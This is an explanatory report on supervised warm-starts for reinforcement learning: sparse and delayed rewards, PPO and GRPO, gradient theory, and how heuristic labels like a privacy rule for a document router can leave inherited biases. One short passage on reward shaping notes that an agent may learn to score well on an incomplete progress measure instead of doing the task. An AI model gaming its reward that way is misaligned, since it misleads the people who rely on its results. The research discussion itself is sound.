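# Supervised warm-start before reinforcement learning: cloning a heuristic to overcome sparse rewards, and the biases it can pass on

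## Background: agents, delayed rewards and two stages of training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward next time. This works badly when reward is rare, because an agent that never succeeds gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. A common remedy, usually called a supervised warm start, splits training into two stages. Engineers first collect examples of what to do in many situations, from experts or from a simple rule, and train the agent to imitate these examples. They then train the same agent further with reinforcement learning.

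Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus give a typical case from robotics in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*. A robot arm has to pick up an object and put it down at a goal, and it receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. An arm that moves at random may hardly ever earn the reward, while one that begins by imitating demonstrations can earn it early. Developers of language models also start with imitation, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. The model first learns to reproduce example answers and then learns from rewards. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still counts sparse rewards among the fundamental challenges of reinforcement learning, particularly in tasks with many steps.

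### A router with twenty decisions

Suppose a user has a question about a long document that contains private details. A router cuts the document into 20 chunks and sends each one either to a small language model on the user's own machine or to a stronger model that an outside company runs. The local model then assembles the 20 outputs into an answer. A judge looks at the result once, at the end, and awards a single score. The score is 1 if the answer is as good as the remote model would have given with the whole document in front of it, and if the router sent out no private detail that the answer didn't need. Otherwise it is 0. (Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, built the working router behind this example, with a score that also subtracts a graded penalty for leaked details.)

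In standard terms, the *state* s_t is the information available to the router at step t: the document, the position of the current chunk and the choices so far. The *action* a_t is "local" or "remote". A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, with all 20 states and actions and the resulting reward. A single document can be routed in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways.

The *return* from a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the attempt. Many tasks discount later rewards, but this isn't necessary for the router. Since the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same number R at every step. Chunks 3 and 17 both get a return of 1 or both get 0, even if only chunk 17 affected the outcome.

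The *policy*, written π_θ(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The symbol θ denotes the adjustable weights of a neural network. If the router sends chunk 4 to the remote model eight times in ten, then π_θ(remote | s_4) = 0.8. Without this randomness, the router would make the same 20 choices on every attempt at a document, and its scores would contain no information about any other routing.

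### Sparse and delayed are different problems

A *delayed* reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every attempt or step and appears only on success. These are distinct properties, but people often conflate them. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) records the common view that feedback in sparse-reward tasks comes late or not at all, so solving them means connecting actions to distant consequences. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects to treating the two as one. The router's reward could have either property without the other. If the judge gave a percentage instead of a pass or fail, every attempt would end with an informative number, but 20 steps late, so the reward would be delayed but not sparse. If a document had one chunk and its answer passed once in ten thousand attempts, the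 reward would be sparse with almost no delay. With twenty chunks and a strict pass-or-fail judge, the reward can easily be both.

The two also cause different kinds of failure. Sparse rewards mainly make exploration hard, because the agent has to stumble on a success before it can learn from one. Delayed rewards make it hard to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit, a problem called credit assignment. The survey illustrates the difference with a task in which an agent must pick up a key and later open a door with it before finding a reward. The agent first has to reach the reward through exploration, and credit assignment then has to trace that success back to picking up the key.

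The survey formally defines sparsity as a property of the task. A task is sparse if, even under the most informative policy, knowing the agent's action adds little on average to what one could already predict about the return. In day-to-day training, however, how often the current policy succeeds matters more. Successes may be very rare for a router that chooses by coin flip and common for a better router working on the same documents. A warm start changes the policy but not the task, so it can make successes more frequent. It doesn't remove the delay, because the imitator still gets one score for 20 choices.

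### The policy gradient

Most of the reinforcement learning discussed here belongs to one family, policy gradient methods. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights as

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over all N steps in a batch of attempts. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the change to the weights that would make the action just taken more likely. The estimated *advantage*, Â_t, sets the size and sign of that change, so actions that did better than expected become more likely and the others less likely. The update averages these changes over the batch.

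The exact advantage is A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s), where q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and v(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. If the router passes three attempts in ten and the algorithm uses that rate as its estimate of v, a passing attempt has an estimated advantage of 0.7 and a failing one −0.3. After a pass, all 20 choices become more likely, including those that made no difference. An irrelevant choice also appears in failed attempts, which make it less likely, and over enough attempts the increases and decreases cancel. This takes many attempts, which is why researchers work on better estimates of the advantage.

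One way to get them is to train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, normally does this. For the router, the simplest estimate is Â_t = R − V(s_t), where V is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 just before chunk 13 and the attempt then fails, the choice on chunk 13 gets −0.6. If the prediction has fallen to 0.1 by chunk 18, the choice there gets only −0.1. A good critic can therefore concentrate the penalty on fewer choices, but it doesn't isolate a single one, because R still depends on everything that happens afterwards.

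PPO also limits how far one round of updates can go. It divides the new probability of each action, p_new, by the old one, p_old, and maximizes the average over all steps of

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

With ε = 0.2, raising a successful action's probability from 0.50 adds nothing to the objective beyond 0.60 in that round. For an action that starts at 0.01, the limit is 0.012. Schulman and colleagues compared variants with and without this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty, the average was −0.39, because a very low score on one task pulled it below that of the random policy.

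For a large language model a critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically about as big as the policy, and that it is hard to train when only the last token (the unit of text in which a model writes) gets a score. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the critic and makes several attempts at the same problem. Attempt i gets the advantage

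$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and, when the only score comes at the end, every step of the attempt gets that same value. Take eight attempts at routing one document, of which two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight pass. A group with equal rewards teaches nothing, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training set-up that keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage and waits until it has enough of them to fill a batch.

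GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem, so it often runs with far more samples per problem than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a lot of weight, so one pass among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about 7.9. The pass-or-fail version is still in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a reward of 1 when an automatic verifier accepts the answer and 0 when it doesn't.

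Clipping limits how much a policy changes in a single round of updates, but the changes can still add up over hundreds of rounds. Many set-ups therefore add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model produced by the imitation stage, according to *DeepSeekMath*. The penalty then pulls the policy back towards what it learned in that stage, including any mistakes.

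### The cloning loss

The imitation stage is ordinary supervised learning. Researchers call it *behaviour cloning* when the learner is an agent in general and *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) when it is a language model. For the router, someone has to supply a label y_t for each chunk. A very simple rule will do: "local" if the chunk contains a private detail, "remote" if it doesn't. This is a *heuristic label*, a target action that comes from a rule, script, search or solver without knowledge of which action would earn the most reward. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one document is

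$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{20}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the label is "local" and the router gives "local" a probability of 0.5, that chunk adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss reaches zero only when the router gives the rule's label a probability of 1 on every chunk.

Its gradient has the same building block as the policy gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ. *DeepSeekMath* uses this to put imitation and reinforcement learning into one formula, where they differ in the source of the actions and in the weight on each one:

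| Method | Source of the actions | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The labels | Always 1 |
| PPO | The router's own attempts | Advantage with the critic's help, subject to clipping |
| GRPO | Several of the router's own attempts at one document | Score relative to the group, subject to clipping |

Jiang and colleagues rewrite cloning as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π_θ(y | x) when the model's own output y to the input x matches the label, and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely the model picks an unlikely action. Suppose the router gives the labelled action a probability of 0.01. It would pick that action about once in a hundred attempts, but each time the reward would be 100, so on average the push towards the action is as strong as if the router had picked it every time. An ordinary reward has no such correction.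 If a good action has a probability of 0.01, it is rewarded only about once in a hundred attempts, and the reward is no larger than usual.

A label specifies an action whether or not the agent has ever tried it, and the router gets 20 labels per document. A reward only scores the actions that the agent tried, so a failing score of 0 doesn't show which other routing would have passed. But the score measures what the designers want, at least as far as they managed to write it down, while the cloning loss measures agreement with the rule. Because R does not appear in L_BC, the loss gives wrong labels the same weight as right ones.

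### Three places to start from

"Training from scratch" can mean quite different things, and comparisons of warm starts are hard to read without knowing which starting policy they involve.

A network with *random weights* hasn't learned anything yet, so as a router it may well send each chunk either way with a probability near one half, whatever the chunk contains. A *pretrained language model* has learned to predict large amounts of text. If instructed to protect private details, it may route quite sensibly without having seen any routing labels, but it also has tendencies that nobody chose for this task. A *cloned policy* has been trained on labels for the task itself, and may have started as either of the other two. A router can also combine a pretrained text encoder with a decision component that starts with random weights.

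The word "pretrained" is also ambiguous. For Wexler and colleagues, a warm start means beginning from a pretrained *behavioural* policy, one that has already learned to perform the task through imitation or earlier reinforcement learning. A pretrained language model, however, may not be able to perform the task. In this report, "warm start" means beginning reinforcement learning from a cloned policy, and "fine-tuning" on its own means the reinforcement learning that follows, even though supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also has the term in its name.

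*DeepSeekMath* pretrained a model on text, applied SFT on worked solutions, then used GRPO on about 144,000 questions taken from the SFT data. The GRPO stage raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. Accuracy figures like these can't show which habits from the worked solutions remained after GRPO.

Any warm start raises the question of which properties of the labels survive reinforcement learning, and the question matters more when the labels come from a cruder source. For example, a user might ask which of two clinics is closer to her home. The rule keeps her address local because it is private, and the weaker local model gets the distance wrong. The judge would have accepted a routing that sent the address out. A router cloned from the rule will start fine-tuning with a strong tendency to repeat this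 mistake on every similar document, along with a good tendency to keep irrelevant names and phone numbers local. Fine-tuning might correct the mistake, leave it in place, or destroy the good tendency. A mistake that remains is an *inherited bias*, a systematic departure from the best behaviour that comes from the labels and outlasts the reinforcement learning. The outcome depends partly on *coverage*, the probability that the starting policy still gives to the better behaviour, and partly on what the score can detect.

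## Why a randomly initialised agent learns little from a sparse reward

A randomly initialised agent can fail to learn from a sparse reward for three reasons. It may never sample a success. The gradient may be too small to use, even when computed exactly. And when the agent does succeed, a late reward doesn't show which step led to it. Extra attempts can help the agent find a rare success, but they can't enlarge the exact gradient.

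### How often a random agent succeeds

In the worst case for the earlier router with 20 chunks, exactly one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible routings passes. A router that flips a coin for each chunk would then pass once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. If GRPO makes eight attempts per document, only about one group in 131,000 contains a pass, and the router learns nothing from the other groups.

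Suppose the router makes the right choice on each chunk with probability 0.9, independently of the other chunks. It passes with probability 0.9^20, about 12%, and a group of eight attempts contains at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^8, about 65%. Raising the accuracy per chunk from 0.5 to 0.9 makes passes about 127,000 times as common.

| Chance of the right choice on each chunk | Attempts that pass | Groups of eight with at least one pass |
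|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 131,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 97% |

A router that is right on 90% of chunks still fails on seven out of eight documents, which makes it too unreliable to deploy. But it may be good enough as a starting policy for reinforcement learning.

Both assumptions matter a lot. If only five chunks affected the score, a router flipping coins would pass about once in 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning could probably begin without a warm-start. A router that imitates a rule doesn't make independent mistakes, so if the rule always mishandles one kind of chunk, the router may fail on almost every document that contains it, whatever its average accuracy.

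Much larger agents run into the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter language model that had to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench. The model succeeded so rarely that in nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed. Earlier changes had made the training stable, but at step 146 only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Sparse rewards may not be the only cause, since about 280 training problems is also very few for such a hard task.

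Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case, in which a language model never samples a correct answer to a graph-search problem. They tried methods that add denser rewards, encourage more varied attempts or assign credit more precisely, but none of them got training started.

### Tiny gradients without any sampling error

With 20 binary choices, a computer could skip the sampling and average over all 1,048,576 routings, weighting each by its probability. This gives the exact gradient. Let p_t be the probability of the right choice on chunk t, so that the expected reward is V = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_20. If the network produces a raw score z_t for each chunk, and the logistic function turns that score into p_t, then

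$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_t} = V\,(1-p_t)$$

When every p_t is 0.5, this is about 0.0000005. When every p_t is 0.9, it is about 0.012, or 25,000 times as large. Improving one choice barely changes the expected reward when the other 19 are almost certain to include a mistake.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a result of this kind for a chain of H + 2 states. The agent always starts at one end, has four actions in each state, and finds a reward only at the other end. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes that the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 in every state. It also assumes the simplest possible policy, in which the adjustable weights are the action probabilities themselves. The exact gradient then satisfies

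$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V \rVert \le \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}$$

The same bound holds for many higher derivatives, so a method that also uses curvature would get stuck too. The proposition covers the ordinary gradient only from about H = 560. At H = 600 the bound is around 10^−72, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Yet the policy's expected return is still at least 75 below the best possible, and returns can't exceed 601.

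A starting policy can easily meet this condition by accident. Almost any policy chosen without knowledge of the task gives at least one of the four actions in each state a probability below 1/4, and in some version of the chain those actions are the correct ones.

A small gradient normally suggests that training has nearly finished. Agarwal and colleagues use the *distribution mismatch coefficient* to describe when this inference is safe:

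$$D = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s) is the probability that a training attempt starts in s. If D is moderate, a small enough gradient implies a nearly optimal policy, at least for the simple policies in the proposition. In the chain, every attempt starts in the same state, so D is infinite. Dividing instead by how often the current policy visits each state gives a finite ratio, but that ratio grows at least as fast as 4^H.

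The router has a similar ratio. A perfect router always reaches chunk 20 with all 19 earlier choices right, while a coin-flipping router does so on average once in 524,288 attempts, a ratio of 524,288. If the router instead has a 0.9 probability of choosing correctly at each chunk, the ratio falls to about 7.

The proposition applies only to methods that follow the policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues point out that older algorithms designed for exploration solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

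### Rewards that hardly vary

A gradient can also vanish when the agent is earning a mediocre reward rather than none. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that what counts is how much the reward varies between the model's own outputs. For an input x, with rewards r between −1 and 1, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,J(x)\cdot \mathrm{STD}\left[r(x,y)\right]^{2/3}$$

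V(x) is the expected reward on that input, L is the length of the output in tokens, and J(x) measures how much a small change in the weights can change the network's raw token scores. The standard deviation is over outputs y that the model would produce. The average reward doesn't appear. If every output the model is likely to write scores 0.3, the gradient is close to zero, even if an output that scores 1 exists.

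The proof splits the outputs into two sets, according to whether their rewards are within a cutoff c of the average. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, so raising one output's probability lowers others. When the rewards are almost equal, as in the first set, these effects nearly cancel, and the set contributes at most 2LJc to the gradient. Outputs with rewards further from the average can have a larger effect, but they are rare. Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4LJ × STD²/c². Setting c = STD^(2/3) makes the two limits 2LJ × STD^(2/3) and 4LJ × STD^(2/3), which add up to 6LJ × STD^(2/3).

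This is only an upper limit, and it can be very loose. For the coin-flipping router, the standard deviation is about 0.001 and its 2/3 power is about 0.01, but the direct calculation above gave a far smaller gradient. The theorem is useful mainly because it holds for any reward and any network with a softmax output. A companion result extends it to PPO.

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are much smaller than current models. Three of the datasets had a considerable number of inputs where the reward was low and hardly varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the model must answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often just continued the text, so nearly all its outputs were about equally bad. PPO barely changed the average training reward, which went from 0.110 to 0.102, while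 supervised training on reference answers raised it to 0.493. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews where few inputs had this problem, PPO reached 0.890 and supervised training 0.880.

These results leave open whether small gradients caused the failure. A language model has so many possible outputs that PPO may not have sampled the good ones. So Razin and colleagues ran a second experiment on small image and text classifiers, with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each classifier to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example, and then rewarded a single label. For 10% of the examples, the rewarded label was outside the set the classifier had learned. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training on the same labels did so quickly.

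In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning takes grows at least in proportion to 1/STD², while the time supervised training takes grows at most in proportion to ln(1/STD). With a standard deviation of 0.001, 1/STD² is 1,000,000 and ln(1/STD) is about 7, before constant factors.

### Finding the step that earned the reward

A late reward slows learning even when successes are common. Suppose only chunk 17 affects the score and the router flips a coin for every chunk. Half of its attempts pass, so the gradient is not tiny. Each attempt has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, which moves every chunk's raw score up or down by 0.25. Chunk 17's score always moves in the right direction, but the other 19 scores move in random directions.

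After N attempts, the useful change adds up to 0.25N, while the random changes from the 19 irrelevant steps have a typical combined size of 0.25√(19N). The useful part exceeds the random part after 19 attempts, or after 199 attempts if there are 199 irrelevant steps.

This problem is severe for language-model agents that search and use tools, because only a few of their searches and decisions support the final answer (*ECHO*, 2026). Training without a critic makes it worse, according to *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026).

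*Self-Credit* (2026) has the model write summaries that cite the earlier turns with critical evidence. It then compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and uses the comparison to adjust the advantages of the cited turns. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 8.5 points above the strongest competing reinforcement learning method on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents. But it can only make this comparison if some attempts succeed. Most of the evidence also comes from fairly short tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts the trajectories in existing evaluations at 5 to 30 turns.

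Sampling noise is only part of the difficulty. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task in which delayed reward severely slows learning even when every gradient is exact. In each main state of a chain, the agent can take a reward of about 0.5 and stop, or move on with no immediate reward and eventually collect almost 1. Moving on is better only if the agent also acts well in later states. At first it doesn't, so the gradient correctly lowers the probability of moving on.

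Once the later states have improved, moving on becomes worthwhile, but by then its probability is very low. In a softmax policy, the gradient for an action is proportional to that action's probability, so the recovery is slow. The time needed in one state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two places closer to the end. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next in this sequence takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion, ignoring constants. In full, the number of updates is at least

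$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where |S| is the number of states, η the step size, γ the discount factor, and c_1 and c_2 are fixed constants. The theorem assumes a separate weight for every action in every state, a small step size, a discount factor above 0.96 and a large number of states. On exploration its assumptions are generous. The initial policy is uniform, and attempts start in every state equally often, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is at most |S|. No state has more than three actions.

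Li and colleagues constructed this example as a worst case, and their theorem applies only to the plain softmax policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the *natural* policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how the weights affect the policy, gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates when gradients are exact. PPO is closer to the natural version, so the theorem is weak evidence of how fast PPO would learn the same task.

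### When intermediate rewards mislead

Adding intermediate rewards to a task with a sparse, late reward can backfire, as Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) showed in *PC-PG* with a task modelled on a combination lock. The agent's first action sends it to one of two locks, each with H levels. At every level, one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead state it cannot leave. Opening one lock gives a reward of 5 and opening the other gives 2. Each correct step also gives a reward of −1/H, while entering a dead state gives 0.

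The agent thus gets informative feedback almost immediately, but the feedback is misleading. With H = 5, a random agent that takes a correct first step incurs a penalty of 0.2 and then has one chance in 10,000 of finishing. On average, its return is about 0.22 lower than if it had gone straight to a dead state. The gradient therefore points away from the solution, and it isn't especially small.

PPO found the best reward in all 20 runs when H was 2, and in none when H was 5, 10 or 15. Adding an exploration bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar situations, raised the success rate at those three lengths to between 40% and 55%. With the bonus, the agent often reached the end of one lock, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and the agent never went back to try the other. The paper's method keeps a collection of earlier policies that together cover both locks, and it succeeded in every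 run.

Exploration bonuses need a workable measure of what is unfamiliar, and even with good ones an agent may have to cover the whole state space before it finds a reward, as *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) points out. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress, needs a measure of progress that leads to the goal. A curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to the hard one, needs neighbouring tasks to be similar and a nearly optimal policy for the first task. The paper shows that, under these conditions, a curriculum can reduce an exponential bound on training time to a polynomial one.

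Shaping can also go wrong, though less dramatically, when the measure of progress is incomplete. An agent may then learn to score well on that measure instead of doing the task, a risk that *PBSD* (2026) raises for search agents. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), a system that looks for short quantum circuits, addresses a similar risk by training in two phases. The first phase rewards each step according to how close the current state is to the target, because an untrained model would never earn the natural reward of 1 for a complete solution. This could teach a greedy strategy, so the second phase uses the plain reward of 0 or 1.

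Adding easier tasks can help a model learn when denser rewards don't. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search experiments, adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the original hard problem, with no change to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### A short supervised stage

Razin and colleagues first tried some standard adjustments to reinforcement learning. A higher *temperature* makes the model's choices more random, and an *entropy bonus* rewards it for keeping them random. The table gives the average training reward on NarrativeQA.

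| Change to the default PPO training | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised training first | 0.537 |

None of the adjustments beat the default. A higher learning rate enlarges the update for the whole batch, so inputs with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. More randomness can produce a gradient, but with so many possible texts, that gradient is unlikely to point towards a good answer. Supervised training alone had already reached 0.493, so most of the gain in the last row came from the labels.

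The supervised stage could be short. With a stage that used only 1% of the labelled inputs, reinforcement learning on some datasets reached 96% of the reward it got after a full supervised stage. On NarrativeQA this took 40% of the usual supervised training steps. The short stage also left far fewer inputs with nearly constant rewards, which fits the explanation that it works partly by giving reinforcement learning a usable gradient. Razin and colleagues didn't test larger models or rewards learned from human feedback, and they note that their search for alternatives was not exhaustive. Their labels were the datasets' own reference answers, which are presumably much better than a crude rule's output.

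The examples can come from a planning algorithm instead of people. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) used one to search for successful attempts, trained a policy to imitate them, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They illustrate the benefit with a simulated car that earns a reward only for getting up a hill. When the policy's weights started at random values, they wandered without direction because the expected return was flat around them. The same algorithm converged when the weights started in a region where the expected return sloped. The search requires a simulator that can return to any state it has already visited.

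## Heuristic labels and behaviour cloning

Morere and colleagues' planner searched until it found successful attempts for the policy to imitate. Many warm starts use cruder heuristic labels instead, which a script can produce for a million situations with little effort beyond running it.

An expert demonstration, by contrast, comes from someone trying to do the task well, who can make exceptions. In the earlier two-clinic example, an expert would read the question first and might send out the user's address because the answer depends on it. Researchers use the terms loosely. For example, *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (Blübaum and Heindorf, 2024) describes paths from a breadth-first search as expert demonstrations.

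Developers can also express rough knowledge of a task as a number instead of an action. A shaped reward might add 0.05 to the score for every private chunk that stays local. A heuristic value estimate might put the router's chance of passing at 0.7 after twelve chunks. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers while it runs, so a badly shaped reward can distort the objective throughout training. By contrast, a wrong label affects only the starting policy, provided the developers stop using the labels once reinforcement learning begins.

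### A privacy rule as the labeller

Hui and colleagues trained their Privacy-R1 router in two phases. Their system splits a query into chunks of one sentence each, and a pretrained encoder with fixed weights turns each chunk into a vector. A small Transformer network, the only part that is trained, then reads all the vectors together and outputs, for each chunk, a probability of sending it to the remote model.

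In the first phase, the router learns to imitate the simple rule from the earlier example, which labels a chunk "local" if it contains any personal data and "remote" if it doesn't. Training minimizes binary cross-entropy, which is the cloning loss for two actions.

The second phase is PPO with the reward

$$R = G - \lambda\,\ell^2$$

G is 1 if a language model judge rates the final answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The leak ℓ is the fraction of the user's personal details that reached the remote model, and λ (5 by default) sets the size of the penalty for a leak.

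Whether an exception to the rule increases this reward depends on how many personal details the query contains. If there are two, the penalty for sending out one of them is 5 × 0.5² = 1.25, which is more than a good answer can add to the reward. Following the rule then gives a higher reward, even if the answer needs that detail. The penalty for sending out one detail falls to 0.56 if there are three and 0.2 if there are five. In these cases, an exception increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a good answer by more than the penalty.

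Hui and colleagues tested the router on PUPA, a set of real user queries, and Med-PCD, a set of medical conversations, which average 2.9 and 4.6 personal details respectively. The details in Med-PCD are fictional ones that GPT-5 inserted into anonymized text. The table gives results on Med-PCD for five local models. Quality is the percentage of answers that the judge accepted, and leakage is the average percentage of personal details that reached the remote model.

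| Local model | Everything local: quality | Cloned rule: quality | Cloned rule: leakage | After PPO: quality | After PPO: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.5 | 40.8 | 3.5 | 75.3 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.1 | 55.6 | 3.1 | 81.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 70.5 | 2.5 | 89.5 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3 | 69.1 | 2.8 | 87.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.1 | 71.0 | 3.0 | 88.4 | 12.0 |

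The rule is useful, since the clone beats the all-local router by 11 to 16 points. PPO then adds another 17 to 35 points, but only 3 to 10 on PUPA. The effect of exceptions to the rule may be part of the reason, because each leak counts for more when a query has fewer details.

Only part of PPO's gain in quality comes from leaking more. Hui and colleagues also trained a router with λ = 20, using Qwen2-7B as the local model. It reached 79.2% quality with 1.2% leakage, compared with 71.0% and 3.0% for the clone.

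Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. When they replaced ℓ² with ℓ, quality hardly changed, but the share of test cases in which the router leaked more than 80% of the personal details rose from 1.1% to 16.2%. They conclude that the squared penalty makes the router safer. But ℓ is larger than ℓ² for any leak between 0 and 1, so with the same λ the unsquared penalty should discourage leaks more. The difference may come from another setting or from chance variation in training.

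None of these results measures the benefit of the warm-up. Hui and colleagues compare the full method with cloning alone, which isolates PPO's contribution, but they report no run in which PPO starts from random weights.

The stated reason for the warm-up is that the reward is sparse and delayed, but the leak penalty makes this reward less sparse than a plain pass or fail. Suppose a query has four personal details in four different chunks, and the router decides where to send each chunk by coin flip. Its penalty averages about 1.6 and ranges from 0 to 5, so its attempts get different scores even if the judge rejects every answer. PPO could probably learn to keep private chunks local from the penalty alone. The warm-up may still save time or lead to a better final router, but only a run without it could show whether it does.

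### How much the labeller checks

The privacy rule assigns an action based only on the chunk, without using the user's question or whether the answer turned out well. Other labellers use more information.

*OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot navigation system that uses a scored rule to produce labels. The policy chooses a point at most 1.35 metres away for the robot to head for, and a separate controller works out how to drive there. The rule scores a set of directions around the direction of the final goal. It gives each one credit for progress and subtracts a penalty for coming close to obstacles, taking their movement into account. The direction with the highest score becomes the label. The score is a guess about what will work, so a rule like this could lead a robot into a dead end that points towards the goal.

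The OASIS rule also influences training after the cloning stage. During reinforcement learning, it sometimes chooses the robot's action instead of the policy, with a probability that falls from 25% to 17% over the 1,600 training episodes. A second term in the training objective penalizes the policy for departing from the rule's labels. The weight on that term starts at 3 and never falls below 0.15. If the rule has a systematic error, reinforcement learning therefore has to overcome continuing pressure to repeat it.

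In five test scenarios, OASIS reached the goal in 77.4% of attempts, while the same type of controller heading straight for the final goal reached it in 68.4%. Hajizadeh and colleagues compared seven methods, but every learned policy had help from the rule, and none of the seven methods used the rule alone. The comparison therefore can't separate the rule's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

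A labeller can also test each action before recommending it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees a board of nine objects and has to put each into one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket is correct for each shape, and the agent must infer the rule from which moves the game accepts. To make training data, a script proposes moves and tries them in the game. The cloning loss applies only to successful moves, while failed ones stay in the history the agent sees.

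After cloning, the agent picked a position with an object on it 99.97% of the time, but it matched the script's exact move only 43.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues treat the first figure as the important one, because this stage is meant to teach the agent to make legal moves. They point out that several moves can be equally good, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

That may not explain the whole gap. The agent named the same bucket as the script only 57.6% of the time. It can't know the hidden rule on its first move, but the game's first response reveals it. An agent told which object to place could therefore get about 8.5 of 9 buckets right, or 94%. Cloning seems to have taught the agent to make legal moves, but mostly not to infer the rule. Some of the shortfall could also come from the agent choosing a different object from the script, which may belong in a different bucket.

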